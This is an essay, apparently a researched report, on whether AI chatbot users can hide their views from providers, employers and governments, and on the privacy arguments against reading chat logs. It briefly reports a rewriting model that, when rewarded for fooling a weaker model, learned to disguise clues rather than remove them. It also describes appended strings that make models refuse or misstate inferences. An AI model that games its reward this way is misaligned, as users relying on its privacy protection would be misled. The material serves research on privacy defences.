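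The benefit to employers is doubtful. The psychologist Cornelius König, who reviewed the research, told *Scientific American* that workers may briefly try harder but tend to get used to monitoring and return to their routines. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) draws on interviews with ten employees and managers and an analysis of nine work-related Reddit forums. The workers described stress, distrust and lower productivity, though people who post about surveillance are more likely than most to have had a bad experience. The LPE Project's survey links intensive productivity monitoring to anxiety and serious injury, but monitoring may not be the cause, because dangerous workplaces may also monitor more.

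Arianna Anaya, who taught writing at a college, discovered that an administrator had been reading her comments on students' essays, some of which were about abuse and eating disorders. A colleague criticised her casual tone, and a few months later the college did not renew her contract, though she doesn't know why. She told Bussewitz that the experience made her "quite paranoid".

The usual advice is to keep private matters off work devices. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society thinks most people already know this, but find switching phones tedious or don't expect personal use of a work device to harm them.

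## Whether users can hide their views

Keeping private questions off a work laptop hides them from the employer, but the AI provider still holds them. Users who worry about a government or anyone else who might someday obtain the provider's log have to share less, delete what they have shared or make it harder to interpret.

### Avoiding a topic

Users who never mention politics can avoid being found by a keyword search for political terms. They also withhold the most revealing topic from a model, but Lee and colleagues' tests showed that other subjects contain clues too. Users can hide their views this way only if they can tell what reveals them.

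Most people are bad at spotting what a model can infer about a writer from a piece of text. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed each of 240 Americans four short invented comments, chosen because a model could infer one trait of the writer from each, such as age, income or occupation. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight traits. They spotted the right one 48% of the time, when random answers would have scored 40%. Only 8% got all four comments right, and 14% got none. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). People who used chatbots daily did no better than people who rarely did.

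The comments were about strangers, and people may know better what gives away their own secrets. The traits also didn't include politics or religion. But the participants knew that each comment contained something revealing, and users get no such warning in ordinary use. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, users rated 77% of the inferences from their own ChatGPT histories as accurate, and 15 of the 18 users were concerned about how the system could have made them. One woman didn't dispute a guess that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't expected her conversations to lead to it.

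Avoidance also costs users the help they came for, such as an answer to Samira's question about her visa.

### Deleting chats and splitting accounts

Deleting a chat protects against someone who gets access to the log later. It doesn't remove saved memories, copies an employer has exported, or copies preserved at the request of police. Temporary modes shorten the time before a chat is deleted, but the provider still receives the prompt. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which many British users misunderstood what deleting their data does.

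Regular deletion hides opinions a user rarely mentions much better than traits that show in nearly everything they write. If a user clears their history every month, a searcher gets a month of text instead of several years. That month probably won't include an opinion the user mentions once a year, but a model can often guess their gender or country from a few dozen messages.

A search for Samira's name will not find a second account under another name, and if that account is with another provider, no single demand will produce both logs. But her IP address, device or bank card could still link the two accounts, and so could the text itself, as Pham and colleagues showed by matching conversations. A model may also recognise the style of people who publish a lot, as Piper found. Splitting accounts gathers the sensitive questions in one place, which makes them easier to find for anyone who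 links that account to Samira.

### Rewriting one's own words

Wang and colleagues also told participants which trait a model had inferred from each comment and asked them to rewrite the comment so that it kept its meaning but the model could no longer infer the trait. Participants succeeded in 28% of cases, and ChatGPT succeeded in 50% when given the same task. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information and replaces it with placeholders, succeeded with 24% of the comments in which it found personal information. When it used vaguer words instead of placeholders, it succeeded with 12%.

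Most failed edits kept the detail that revealed the personal information. One comment said that an MBA had opened doors "career-wise & personally". One participant hid the writer's education by changing "MBA" to "my degree", while another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA". ChatGPT made similar mistakes. In a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, it replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich.

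To compare tactics, the researchers analysed 124 of the rewrites. Some used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| Making the statement ambiguous | 10 of 14 |
| Replacing a detail with something more general | 16 of 24 |
| Leaving the detail out | 26 of 41 |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 7 of 12 |
| Paraphrasing | 27 of 74 |

These success rates are higher than we should expect in practice, because the researchers tried to select equal numbers of successes and failures. The sample also has few examples of the rarer tactics. But it is fairly clear that paraphrasing, the most popular tactic, is the least effective, because it changes the wording but not the facts the model relies on.

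Rewriting a prompt has a more basic limit, because any question clear enough for an assistant to answer is also clear enough for another model to interpret. A user can hide incidental details, but not the subject of the question. Samira can remove her employer's name from a question about sick leave, but she can't get the route of the march without making clear which march she means. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) makes the related argument that most automatic tools damage the text more than they need to because they don't account for why the writer included a detail.

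### Having a model do the rewriting

A user who asks ChatGPT to hide a trait in a text sends OpenAI the original, which doesn't help if the user is worried about OpenAI's logs. A small model running on the user's own computer avoids this. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) trained such a model to rewrite a text, guess the writer's traits from the result, and rewrite it again. The model was tested on invented comments, including a harder set in which the personal information was part of the context. Another model, GLM-5, tried to infer eight traits and scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1.

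| Version of the text | Traits inferred correctly | Meaning kept | Traits inferred (harder set) | Meaning kept (harder set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 1.00 | 78% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's tool for removing personal details | 61% | 0.94 | 73% | 0.90 |
| Repeated rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 | 45% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 0.61 | 38% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 0.42 | 33% | 0.36 |

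GRASP protects privacy best, but its most private setting removes more than half of the text's meaning. The rewrites remain fluent, so a user might not notice that the question has changed until the answer is useless. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting is prone to "utility collapse" on the small local models that keep the text private.

Some traits are also much easier to hide than others. On the ordinary comments, GRASP's most private setting cut correct guesses about location from 47% to 5%, but correct guesses about income only from 56% to 54%. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, point out that rewriting is a weaker defence for traits with few possible values, such as gender or income level, presumably because a model can often guess them from very little. Party affiliation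 in a two-party country has the same problem. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh didn't test political views, and say that their tool would need retraining to hide them.

A rewriting tool can appear to hide a user's views when it doesn't. One version, rewarded whenever the model used in training guessed wrongly, learned to disguise clues instead of deleting them, and the stronger GLM-5 could still recover some of them. This matters for conversation logs because a rewritten prompt may stay in storage for years while the models that could read it improve.

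Hiding an identity involves a similar trade-off. When Li and colleagues asked a model to anonymise 53 interviews, between 11 and 33 remained identifiable, depending on the instruction and on the model that tried to identify the person. Their own tool, which was more successful, first searches the web for details that could identify the person. They also tried a method based on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a text can reveal. At its strictest setting, it prevented every identification but preserved none of the information that their benchmark counted as useful.

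### Adding false signals

A user can add misleading clues instead of removing real ones. Samira could ask about church services or praise the government. How well this works depends on how the searcher weighs the evidence. A decoy has to be as convincing as the real clue it is meant to offset. A hundred questions about recipes would achieve little against Lee and colleagues' best method, which relied on a few revealing texts.

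Users sometimes mislead these systems by accident. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, the system mistook a detail in a job advertisement that one participant had pasted in for a fact about that person, and it treated another participant's single request as a habit. But these errors also show that users can't control which wrong conclusion a model draws. If Samira planted a false clue about church services, it could get her into trouble with a government that also distrusts Christians.

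Yan and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a string of words or symbols that, when added to the end of a text, makes a model refuse to guess the writer's traits. A variant pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. Combined with careful rewriting, this reduced correct guesses from around 50% to below 5% on models whose internal probabilities the program could read. However, someone profiling the writer who knew about the trick could probably delete the string, and its presence would show that the writer had something to hide.

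### When silence counts as evidence

Avoiding a subject can itself tell a searcher something, if the people with something to hide avoid it more than others do. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's users are dissenters. 80% of dissenters avoid politics in their chats, as do 40% of loyal users, perhaps because it bores them. A searcher can update the odds that a silent user is a dissenter with Bayes' rule:

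new odds = old odds × (share of dissenters who are silent / share of loyal users who are silent)

Suppose 1% of users are dissenters, and that 80% of dissenters and 40% of loyal users stay silent about their views. A silent user then has about a 2% chance of being a dissenter, so silence on its own is nearly useless for identifying dissenters. Among 10 million users, about 4 million would be silent, and 98% of those would be loyal.

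The danger comes from combining silence with other evidence. Suppose the searcher also looks for questions about VPNs, questions about emigrating and an interest in foreign news, each five times as common among dissenters (50%) as among loyal users (10%). For a silent user who shows all three, the odds of being a dissenter are 2 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 250 to 99, a probability of about 72%.

This calculation assumes that the signals are independent within each group, so that a loyal user who asks about VPNs is no more likely than other loyal users to follow foreign news. That is implausible, since a loyal student who hopes to study abroad might well show all three signals. If the second and third signals each only double the odds once the searcher knows about the first, the probability is 29%. If they add nothing, it is 9%. A searcher who multiplies the factors without checking that the signals are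 independent will be far too confident.

Even if the signals are independent, the search misses most dissenters. Only one in ten of them would be silent and show all three signals, so among 10 million users it would find 10,000 of the 100,000 dissenters, along with about 4,000 loyal people.

The percentages are invented, but they show that how much silence reveals depends on how other users behave. If 80% of loyal users avoided politics, the same share as dissenters, silence would reveal nothing. Talking can also be safer than silence, which gives dissenters a reason to pretend to be loyal. In this example, 60% of loyal users and 20% of dissenters discuss politics, so if Samira discusses it without saying anything disloyal, the searcher's estimate of the chance that she is a dissenter falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

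Silence can also express a view. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022. The sheets had no forbidden words to censor, but their meaning was obvious.

### Not using AI, and other people's records

Someone who never uses an AI assistant has no conversation log, but they still leave search histories, phone locations and emails. Avoiding AI could also suggest that they have something to hide. It suggests little if many people don't use AI for ordinary reasons, but more in a profession where almost everyone does. Police in Xinjiang already treat avoiding one's front door as suspicious, and a police force might plausibly treat avoiding chatbots the same way. People who want an assistant's help without the log can run a model on their own computer or use a system that keeps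 their conversations unreadable to the provider.

However, users cannot delete what others write about them. Samira's sister might ask an assistant what Samira should take to a protest. A colleague might paste in a long email thread, including Samira's messages, and ask for a summary. Each record is in the other person's account, under that person's settings, and Samira may never learn that it exists. Garimella's audit of ChatGPT memories showed that such records are common.

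The risk that other people will reveal a user's views grows with the number of people who know her. If ten friends and relatives each have an independent 5% chance of mentioning her politics to an assistant in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Someone searching the profiles can also guess her views from theirs, because friends tend to resemble each other. This evidence is weak, and it is likely to mislead if she disagrees with her family.

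Secondhand records about Samira are also less reliable than her own. The sister may have misunderstood her, or a model may attribute pasted text to the wrong person, and Samira can't correct a record she doesn't know about.

### Preference falsification

People hid their views from governments long before computers. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing, under social pressure, a preference that differs from the one a person holds privately. This goes further than silence and includes applauding a leader one despises. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used the idea to explain why some major revolutions took everyone by surprise. People who come to dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable and then lose its support after a small event makes the opposition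 look bigger.

In this account, people differ in how many others have to speak out before they will. Imagine ten people who all want change. One will protest alone, one needs to see one other protester, one needs to see two, and so on up to nine. The first protester brings out the second, the two of them bring out the third, and eventually all ten are protesting. But if the person who needed to see one other protester needs to see two instead, the first protester stays alone. This second group looks content, even though its members have the same opinions as the first.

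If a government could read private opinion, it would know which kind of group it was dealing with. It could arrest the one or two people who would start the protest, or abandon an unpopular policy before anyone took to the streets. The second response would be good for its citizens, but elections by secret ballot already provide much the same information without the names that readable logs would attach to opinions.

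The government would also have this knowledge to itself. Each of the ten would still believe that few others agreed, so the public would continue to overestimate support for the government after the rulers had stopped doing so. But a credible leak showing that most people privately opposed the government might start the protests that the government had hoped to prevent.

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, provide a mathematical model of how people decide what to express. An authority tolerates dissent up to a level *t*, notices even the mildest act with probability *v*, and punishes what it notices in proportion to how far it exceeds *t*, with severity *s*. A person with boldness *b* weighs the wish to speak freely against the expected punishment. If she wants to dissent strongly and surveillance is imperfect, the best level of dissent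 for her to express is

½ × (t + (b − vs) / ((1 − v)s)),

as long as this lies between *t* and the level she really wants. Let *b* be 1, *s* be 1.5 and *t* be 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the strongest dissent. When *v* is 0.2 she expresses 0.34, and when *v* is 0.5 she expresses 0.22. With perfect surveillance she goes no further than the permitted 0.1, because the punishment outweighs her boldness.

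The authority in this model sees only what people express, so anyone can avoid punishment by censoring themselves. If it could also infer what people would like to say, keeping quiet would no longer protect them, and they might have less reason to do it. Or they might stop reading and asking about anything that could reveal their opinions, and perhaps end up with fewer opinions.

Hiding may also protect individuals while harming their cause. Daymude and colleagues simulated an authority that starts out moderate and adjusts its policy step by step. Its success in suppressing dissent depended heavily on how willing people were to endure punishment early on, because punishing many people takes a lot of resources. If everyone hides from the start, the authority can tighten the rules using almost none.

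### The case that hiding still works

The evidence on political inference suggests that users who want to hide their views have a good chance of doing so. In studies by Zaman and Garimella and by Jain and colleagues, models did poorly at inferring political views from real chat logs, even though most of the users had no particular reason to disguise them. Many people's chats contain little evidence of their politics.

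People also change their minds, so a log may record an opinion from three years ago with no sign that the user has since abandoned it. If one person in ten changes their view on an issue each year, about 41% will have done so at least once in five years. Police who rely on an old log might therefore suspect people who now support the government and miss some of its newer critics.

Hiding works better when many people do it, because a model then has less honest text to learn from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem": the more a state represses speech, the less its citizens' behaviour reveals, and the worse its AI performs. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes an abstract of this research, which used an experiment and data on Chinese censorship and found that AI censored less accurately where past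 repression was greater. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, writes that Chinese internet users keep inventing puns and euphemisms, and that platforms still need human censors for ambiguous cases. Law recommends that Chinese people on Western platforms write plainly, so that censors can't collect examples of this coded language.

*The Authoritarian Data Problem*, an article that Yang co-wrote, points out that a state can make up some of the shortfall with text from abroad. Law thinks this helps only partly, because people in China discuss politics differently. But this evidence mostly concerns public posts, whose authors know censors will read them. People are less guarded with a chatbot, as the Chinese official who described secret work to ChatGPT shows. Conversation logs would have a serious data problem only once users believed the police were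 reading them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian make the broadest argument that people can hide their views. They argue that searching for a rare group produces false alarms, that citizens learn which signals the authorities look for and stop sending them, and that local officials distort the data to please their superiors. Better technology shifts these problems without removing them. They also describe a "panopticon bluff", in which a government exaggerates what its AI can detect so that people will censor themselves. The bluff fails once people notice the mistakes. In 2022, for example, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

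False alarms do little to restrain a state that is willing to punish innocent people. A state can also use force when its surveillance fails. Iran's street cameras didn't stop women from defying the dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the government survived the mass protests of January 2026 through extreme violence.

They also accept that AI is much more reliable at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects than at picking unknown critics out of millions. Hiding likewise protects users better from mass screening than from individual investigation. Samira's precautions may keep her off a list that a model compiles from 10 million logs, but an officer who already suspects her can read her remaining chats line by line, compare them with her phone records and question her sister.

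## The privacy and civil-liberties arguments

Samira can make herself harder to find, but this takes time and means giving up some of the help she wanted from her assistant. There are five main arguments that she should not have to hide. They start from different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Chilling effects on inquiry and speech

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because someone may be watching. The argument runs:

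1. People who think an official or employer might read their chats avoid some lawful questions.
2. The answers are valuable to them, and to a democracy that needs informed citizens.
3. Access to conversation logs therefore does harm even if nobody ever uses a log against the person who wrote it.

EFF gives the examples of asking how to get abortion pills or how to protect oneself at a protest.

Courts and scholars have long doubted that surveillance deters people from speaking. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove on why this is hard to test. Nobody can observe what people would have said without surveillance, and if courts took people's word for it, anyone could claim to have been deterred.

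Penney used Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency's internet surveillance as a natural experiment, because millions of people learned of the surveillance in the same month, June 2013. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and compared their views from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles' combined monthly views fell by about 19%, from an average of 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

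A simple before-and-after comparison ignores existing trends, so he also fitted the model

views in month *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dM*,

where *D* is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and *M* is the number of months since. The coefficient *c* measures any sudden drop and *d* any change in the trend. Leaving out the article on Hamas, which attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza, views dropped at once by just under 25%. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month and now shrank by about 26,000 a month.

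Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% that June, so Penney compared the terrorism articles with others that should not have worried anyone. The 30 terrorism articles that survey respondents had rated most sensitive lost 26% of their views, while articles on domestic security agencies lost 19% and articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge", lost 2%. With a further statistical correction, the terrorism articles lost 25% and the security-agency articles lost 7%. The gap between those two groups was therefore 7 percentage points without the correction and 18 with it.

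This is good evidence that some people were deterred, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look steeper. The data are also counts of page views, not people, and can't show whether readers found the same information elsewhere.

Other studies of the same event had similar findings. Penney cites research by Marthews and Tucker that found Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%.

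### Experiments on feeling watched

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Over six weeks, each participant received up to 19 short news articles on sensitive topics. Each article had a 70% chance of being a version about data collection. For example, one ordinary article covered abortion bans in US states, and its data-collection version covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of such bans.

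After reading the surveillance versions, the same people were less comfortable sharing an opinion on the topic, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they would look up information about it fell by 13%, which for someone with an even chance of doing so means a fall from 50% to about 47%. The odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23%.

These effects are small, but the articles raised participants' sense of being watched by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. Everyone in the study already lived with ordinary online tracking, so the experiment measures the effect of being reminded of surveillance, not of surveillance itself. In follow-up discussions, some participants said they held back more in everyday life than in the study, because they trusted the university running it.

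Some studies find no chilling effect. In one experiment in Festic and colleagues' review, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour. The review also includes a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the national security law. The law had no direct effect on what they expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but that fear was linked to more careful privacy settings and more political activity.

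### What chatbot users do

Fear of surveillance does not appear to strongly deter people from confiding in chatbots. About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, found that they tended to tell an interviewing chatbot too much rather than too little.

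Many users may not know who could read their chats. In a survey by DuckDuckGo, which markets its search engine as private, only 25% of respondents knew that the government can subpoena their chats, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*. Others know they are monitored and find ways around it. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) describes Chinese women who discovered that the app Soul was monitoring their intimate chats with an AI boyfriend, including one who learned to avoid the banned words.

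The clearest sign that chatbot users hold back questions concerns abortion, a topic that can lead to prosecution. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people who used chatbots for sexual and reproductive health, half of them in states that ban abortion. Fifteen were comfortable with or neutral about using chatbots for sexual and reproductive health questions in general. But in the states with bans, six avoided asking about abortion, mainly because of the legal risk, and only two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five had asked or would ask and four would not, some because they preferred more reliable sources.

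Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the study left out people who avoid chatbots. No known study has measured what people stop typing when they learn that officials read chat logs. Such a study would be the closest equivalent to Penney's work.

The evidence fits a chilling effect on particular dangerous subjects better than a general one, and the argument mainly concerns the people who face that danger. The growth in chatbot use supports the sceptical reply that people get used to surveillance, but a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. A 5% fall in searches, for example, could mean that everyone searches slightly less or that one person in 20 stops altogether.

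### Freedom of thought

International human rights law allows governments to restrict how people act on their beliefs, but not what they think. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, permits limits on manifesting a religion but none on holding one. Some people extend this protection to chatbots:

1. A government must never punish people for their thoughts or force them to reveal them.
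2. People now do some of their thinking in conversation with AI systems.
3. Reading those conversations is therefore a way of reading thoughts, and governments should not do it.

One respondent quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) uses AI to "think through emotional situations" and finds it easier to ask questions without feeling judged. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if he relies on it as other people rely on memory. A chatbot that remembers someone's plans and doubts might also be part of that person's mind.

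This argument is too broad because it would also protect diaries, drafts and letters, which people use to think and which courts can admit as evidence. A fraudster who plans his scheme with an assistant should not gain an immunity he would lack if he had used a notepad.

A more modest version avoids this objection. It lets a court use a log as evidence of what someone did, but not punish them for beliefs inferred from it. In the vandalism case described earlier, police used a question about smashing windshields as evidence about a real crime. Using Samira's questions about prayer times to put her on a list of Muslims would be different, because she would be listed for an inferred belief. This version therefore rules out searching for dissenters but permits much ordinary police work.

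Chat logs may also harm users before anyone reads them. Tech Policy Press' *The risks of the observer effect from being watched by AI* suggests that users who believe someone is studying their chats may change how they think and feel, as well as what they say. This is speculation, but the harm would be worse than ordinary self-censorship, because people who can't explore an idea may never form the opinion they would otherwise have hidden.

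### Aggregation and context

Solove uses the word "aggregation" for combining scattered facts about a person into something more revealing than any of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity concerns moving facts from one setting to another. Together they support this argument:

1. People share each fact in a particular setting, for a particular reason.
2. Combining facts can reveal things they never shared, and moving a fact can turn it against them.
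3. Their willingness to share each fact therefore doesn't justify combining or moving them.

In Nissenbaum's theory, a flow of information has five features: who the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. If Samira tells an immigration lawyer when her visa expires, all five fit what people expect of lawyers. If the lawyer passes the date to her employer, only the sender, recipient and terms change, but the employer could then time a pay negotiation for the month when losing her job would harm her most.

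Journalists and detectives combine facts about people all the time, and a neighbour who sees Samira buy prayer beads may guess her religion. Someone might object that nobody has a right to stop others from drawing such conclusions, but the effort involved used to limit how often it happened. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that a person has a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even if each entry is public somewhere, because finding the entries used to mean searching courthouses across the country. A language model removes much the same obstacle to searching a person's chats.

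It is harder to decide which flows of information are appropriate, since chatbots are too new to have settled customs. Tran and colleagues showed each user 30 short scenarios in which someone shared that user's ChatGPT conversations. Users minded less if they had consented or if someone had removed names and other identifying details. But it made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a government agency, or whether the purpose was fighting terrorism or personalising advertisements.

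That fits poorly with a theory in which recipients matter. Tran and colleagues suggest that users may object to any sharing, whoever receives the data. Defenders of the theory can reply that consent is one of the conditions of a data flow, and that customs should be judged by whether they serve the purpose of a setting, not by whether a poll supports them. Still, the theory explains why a particular transfer is wrong better than it predicts which transfers users will mind.

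### Domination

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes today, but only because the master allows it. Applied to conversation logs, the argument is:

1. A person is unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with her choices.
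2. Someone who can read her log at will, and act on what it contains, has such power.
3. The power to look therefore wrongs her even if nobody looks.

Unlike the argument from chilling effects, this one doesn't depend on how people behave. Samira would be just as unfree if she asked the AI about everything, not knowing that anyone could read her chats.

In *Chilling Effects* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier give an example of power that affects people without targeting them. They argue that American students have stopped protesting against the Trump administration out of fear, and that "their fear is doing the administration's work for it". The reports they draw on also mention apathy and the effects of technology, so fear is probably only part of the explanation.

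Pettit argues that power dominates people only when nothing forces its holder to respect their interests. Without this condition, the domination argument would condemn almost every institution, including banks, which can see what their customers buy, and police forces, whose officers carry guns. A detective who needs a judge's permission, must tell the suspect afterwards and can lose his job for snooping has less arbitrary power than one who can open any log out of curiosity.

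Domination is a matter of degree, and the worst case may be an employer rather than a police force. Many American employers can read chats in company accounts and dismiss staff without giving a reason for either. If Samira's visa depends on her job, her manager has considerable power over her even without ever opening her chat log.

### Equality

Privacy is worth more to some people than to others. Piper, who is gay, calls anonymity "the only protection for the outcast", because for most of American history gay people could hardly have described their lives under their own names. She accepts that it also protects Nazis. The argument from equality is:

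1. Exposure costs more for people whose religion, sexuality, health or immigration status could lead to punishment or prejudice.
2. Mistaken inferences also fall unevenly. In Zaman and Garimella's test, for instance, most of the wrong guesses about gender were about women.
3. A rule that exposes everyone's logs equally therefore harms people unequally.

A false inference about a user can be as dangerous as an accurate one. One woman in the reproductive-health interviews imagined asking about abortion out of curiosity, then later becoming pregnant and miscarrying. Someone who read her history might conclude that she had ended the pregnancy.

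Disadvantaged people may also have more to lose if they stop confiding in chatbots. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues surveyed 60 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others for *I had nobody to turn to* (2026). Some of the LGBTQ+ respondents thought chatbots might be less biased than the people they knew. But across 15 situations involving health or relationships, LGBTQ+ respondents were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used one. With only 13 people in the comparison group, the true difference could be close to zero. Privacy was only one of their reasons for not using chatbots. They also mentioned that chatbots flatter users, and worried about the effect on their own thinking.

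There is some evidence against the idea that surveillance chills disadvantaged groups more. Festic and colleagues found that women, older people and less educated people were less comfortable online to begin with, but found no consistent evidence that reminders of surveillance affected them more. They didn't compare people by religion, sexuality or immigration status, where the danger is greater.

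One objection to the argument from equality is that uneven errors are a reason to build better models, not to restrict searches. This objection holds if the search has a legitimate purpose. If the purpose is persecution, a more accurate model helps the searcher find more victims. Another objection is that surveillance can protect minorities, who are often the targets of violent extremists. This is true, so the argument supports limits on who can search and why, but not a ban on all searches.

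### Nothing to hide

A common reply to all these arguments is that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to hide. A more careful version is that law-abiding people lose almost nothing when a program scans their chats, and that the gain in safety is worth that small loss.

This is probably right for many people. Most people whose logs a program reads would never hear about it or suffer any consequences. One participant in the reproductive-health study was not worried because a leak would reveal only "a normal human being" with ordinary questions.

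Solove's best-known criticism of the "nothing to hide" argument, from a 2007 essay, is that it treats privacy as a way to conceal wrongdoing. Many privacy harms do not involve concealment. Someone with no secrets can still end up on a list by mistake, and may be unable to see or correct the record that put them there.

Information that is harmless when people share it can also become dangerous later. Dutch Jews who gave their religion to the population register in the 1930s had done nothing wrong and had no reason to think the answer could be used to kill them. An American who asked about a legal abortion in 2021 might have found a year later that her state had banned abortion. The new law would not normally make the earlier abortion a crime, but the record could make police suspicious of a later miscarriage.

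The claim is also limited to each person's own losses. Someone with nothing sensitive in their chat history still benefits when a whistleblower can ask how to report fraud, or when a journalist can protect a source. Such whistleblowers and journalists may be few, so a poll of ordinary users would miss most of what society loses.

### Safety, consent and existing law

Preventing violence and child abuse is a much stronger reason for access. Victims have rights too, and people who live in fear of attack can't speak or meet freely either. The privacy arguments have little force for images of child abuse. A provider can compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. A match is evidence about the file and doesn't require guessing what the user believes. New images and written descriptions take more judgement.

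Violent plans are harder to identify than illegal images, and because attackers are so rare, most of the people a scan flags will be harmless. Success with illegal images is therefore weak evidence that scanning for dangerous people will work as well, though this is no reason for a provider to ignore a specific threat.

Another defence of logging is that users agree to it and benefit from it. An assistant that remembers a user's allergies, for example, gives better recipes. *LLMs for health* (2026) found that people's willingness to share health information with a chatbot rose with the benefits they expected and fell with the risks, and that the link with benefits was two to three times as strong.

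But people can agree to personalisation without agreeing to everything else a log makes possible. Theodore Christakis notes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that most users will never read the terms that give companies broad rights over their chats. The way chatbots talk also encourages people to share more. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, and a few avoided voice chats because they found it too easy to get carried away. Users asked by Tran and colleagues refused, on average, to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even in return for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Consent is therefore a much better justification for remembering a user's allergies than for giving the police or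 an employer the same log.

Finally, some people think existing law is enough. EFF argues that the Fourth Amendment already requires a warrant for chat logs, though it also wants companies to resist bulk demands. Discrimination and labour law also forbid many of the worst uses. But a warrant rule may not cover purchased data, and it doesn't cover logs that providers hand over voluntarily or accounts that employers run.

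People can also rarely challenge secret surveillance in US courts, which require them to show that it has harmed them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's files on civilians because a "subjective 'chill'" was not a sufficient injury. In February 2013, four months before Snowden's disclosures, it dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance as "too speculative". The legal scholar Neil Richards, whom Penney cites, calls this a "brutal paradox", since only the government knows whom it has watched. Wikipedia's owner sued the National Security Agency in 2015, but the case ended in 2023 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful, because the government had invoked state secrets.

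### A user who describes a planned attack

Suppose a man tells his AI assistant that he will shoot his former manager on Friday and asks which entrance has no guard. A reviewer reads the exchange and believes him. Under all five arguments, the provider would be allowed to tell the police.

Deterring people from asking for help with murder is a benefit. The modest version of freedom of thought doesn't protect a user who has gone from imagining an attack to preparing one. Contextual integrity doesn't protect him either, since even a therapist may break confidence to protect someone from a patient. In 1976 California's highest court held that therapists can have a duty to do so.

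The arguments do limit how the provider should act. If it reports every violent fantasy, it will deter novelists and people who want help with thoughts that frighten them. The threshold for reporting can do harm if it is too high, as at Tumbler Ridge, or too low, as in the Strasbourg arrest. Under contextual integrity, the provider could give the police the threat and the man's name, but not three years of chats about his marriage. Under the domination argument, it could give an urgent warning without a judge's approval, but someone independent must check afterwards that the emergency was real. For the sake of equality, this check should also cover who gets reported by mistake, since people with a mental illness or imperfect English may sound more threatening than they are.

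### A user who asks how to organise an illegal strike

Now suppose Samira's laboratory belongs to a public hospital in New York, where state law forbids public employees from striking. Strikers lose two days' pay for every day they strike. She asks her assistant how to organise a one-day strike anyway.

She is also planning to break the law, so illegality alone can't explain why the provider should report the gunman. Her case differs because nobody is likely to die, the penalty is a loss of pay, and the law itself is politically disputed. In 2018 teachers in West Virginia held an unlawful strike and won a 5% pay rise.

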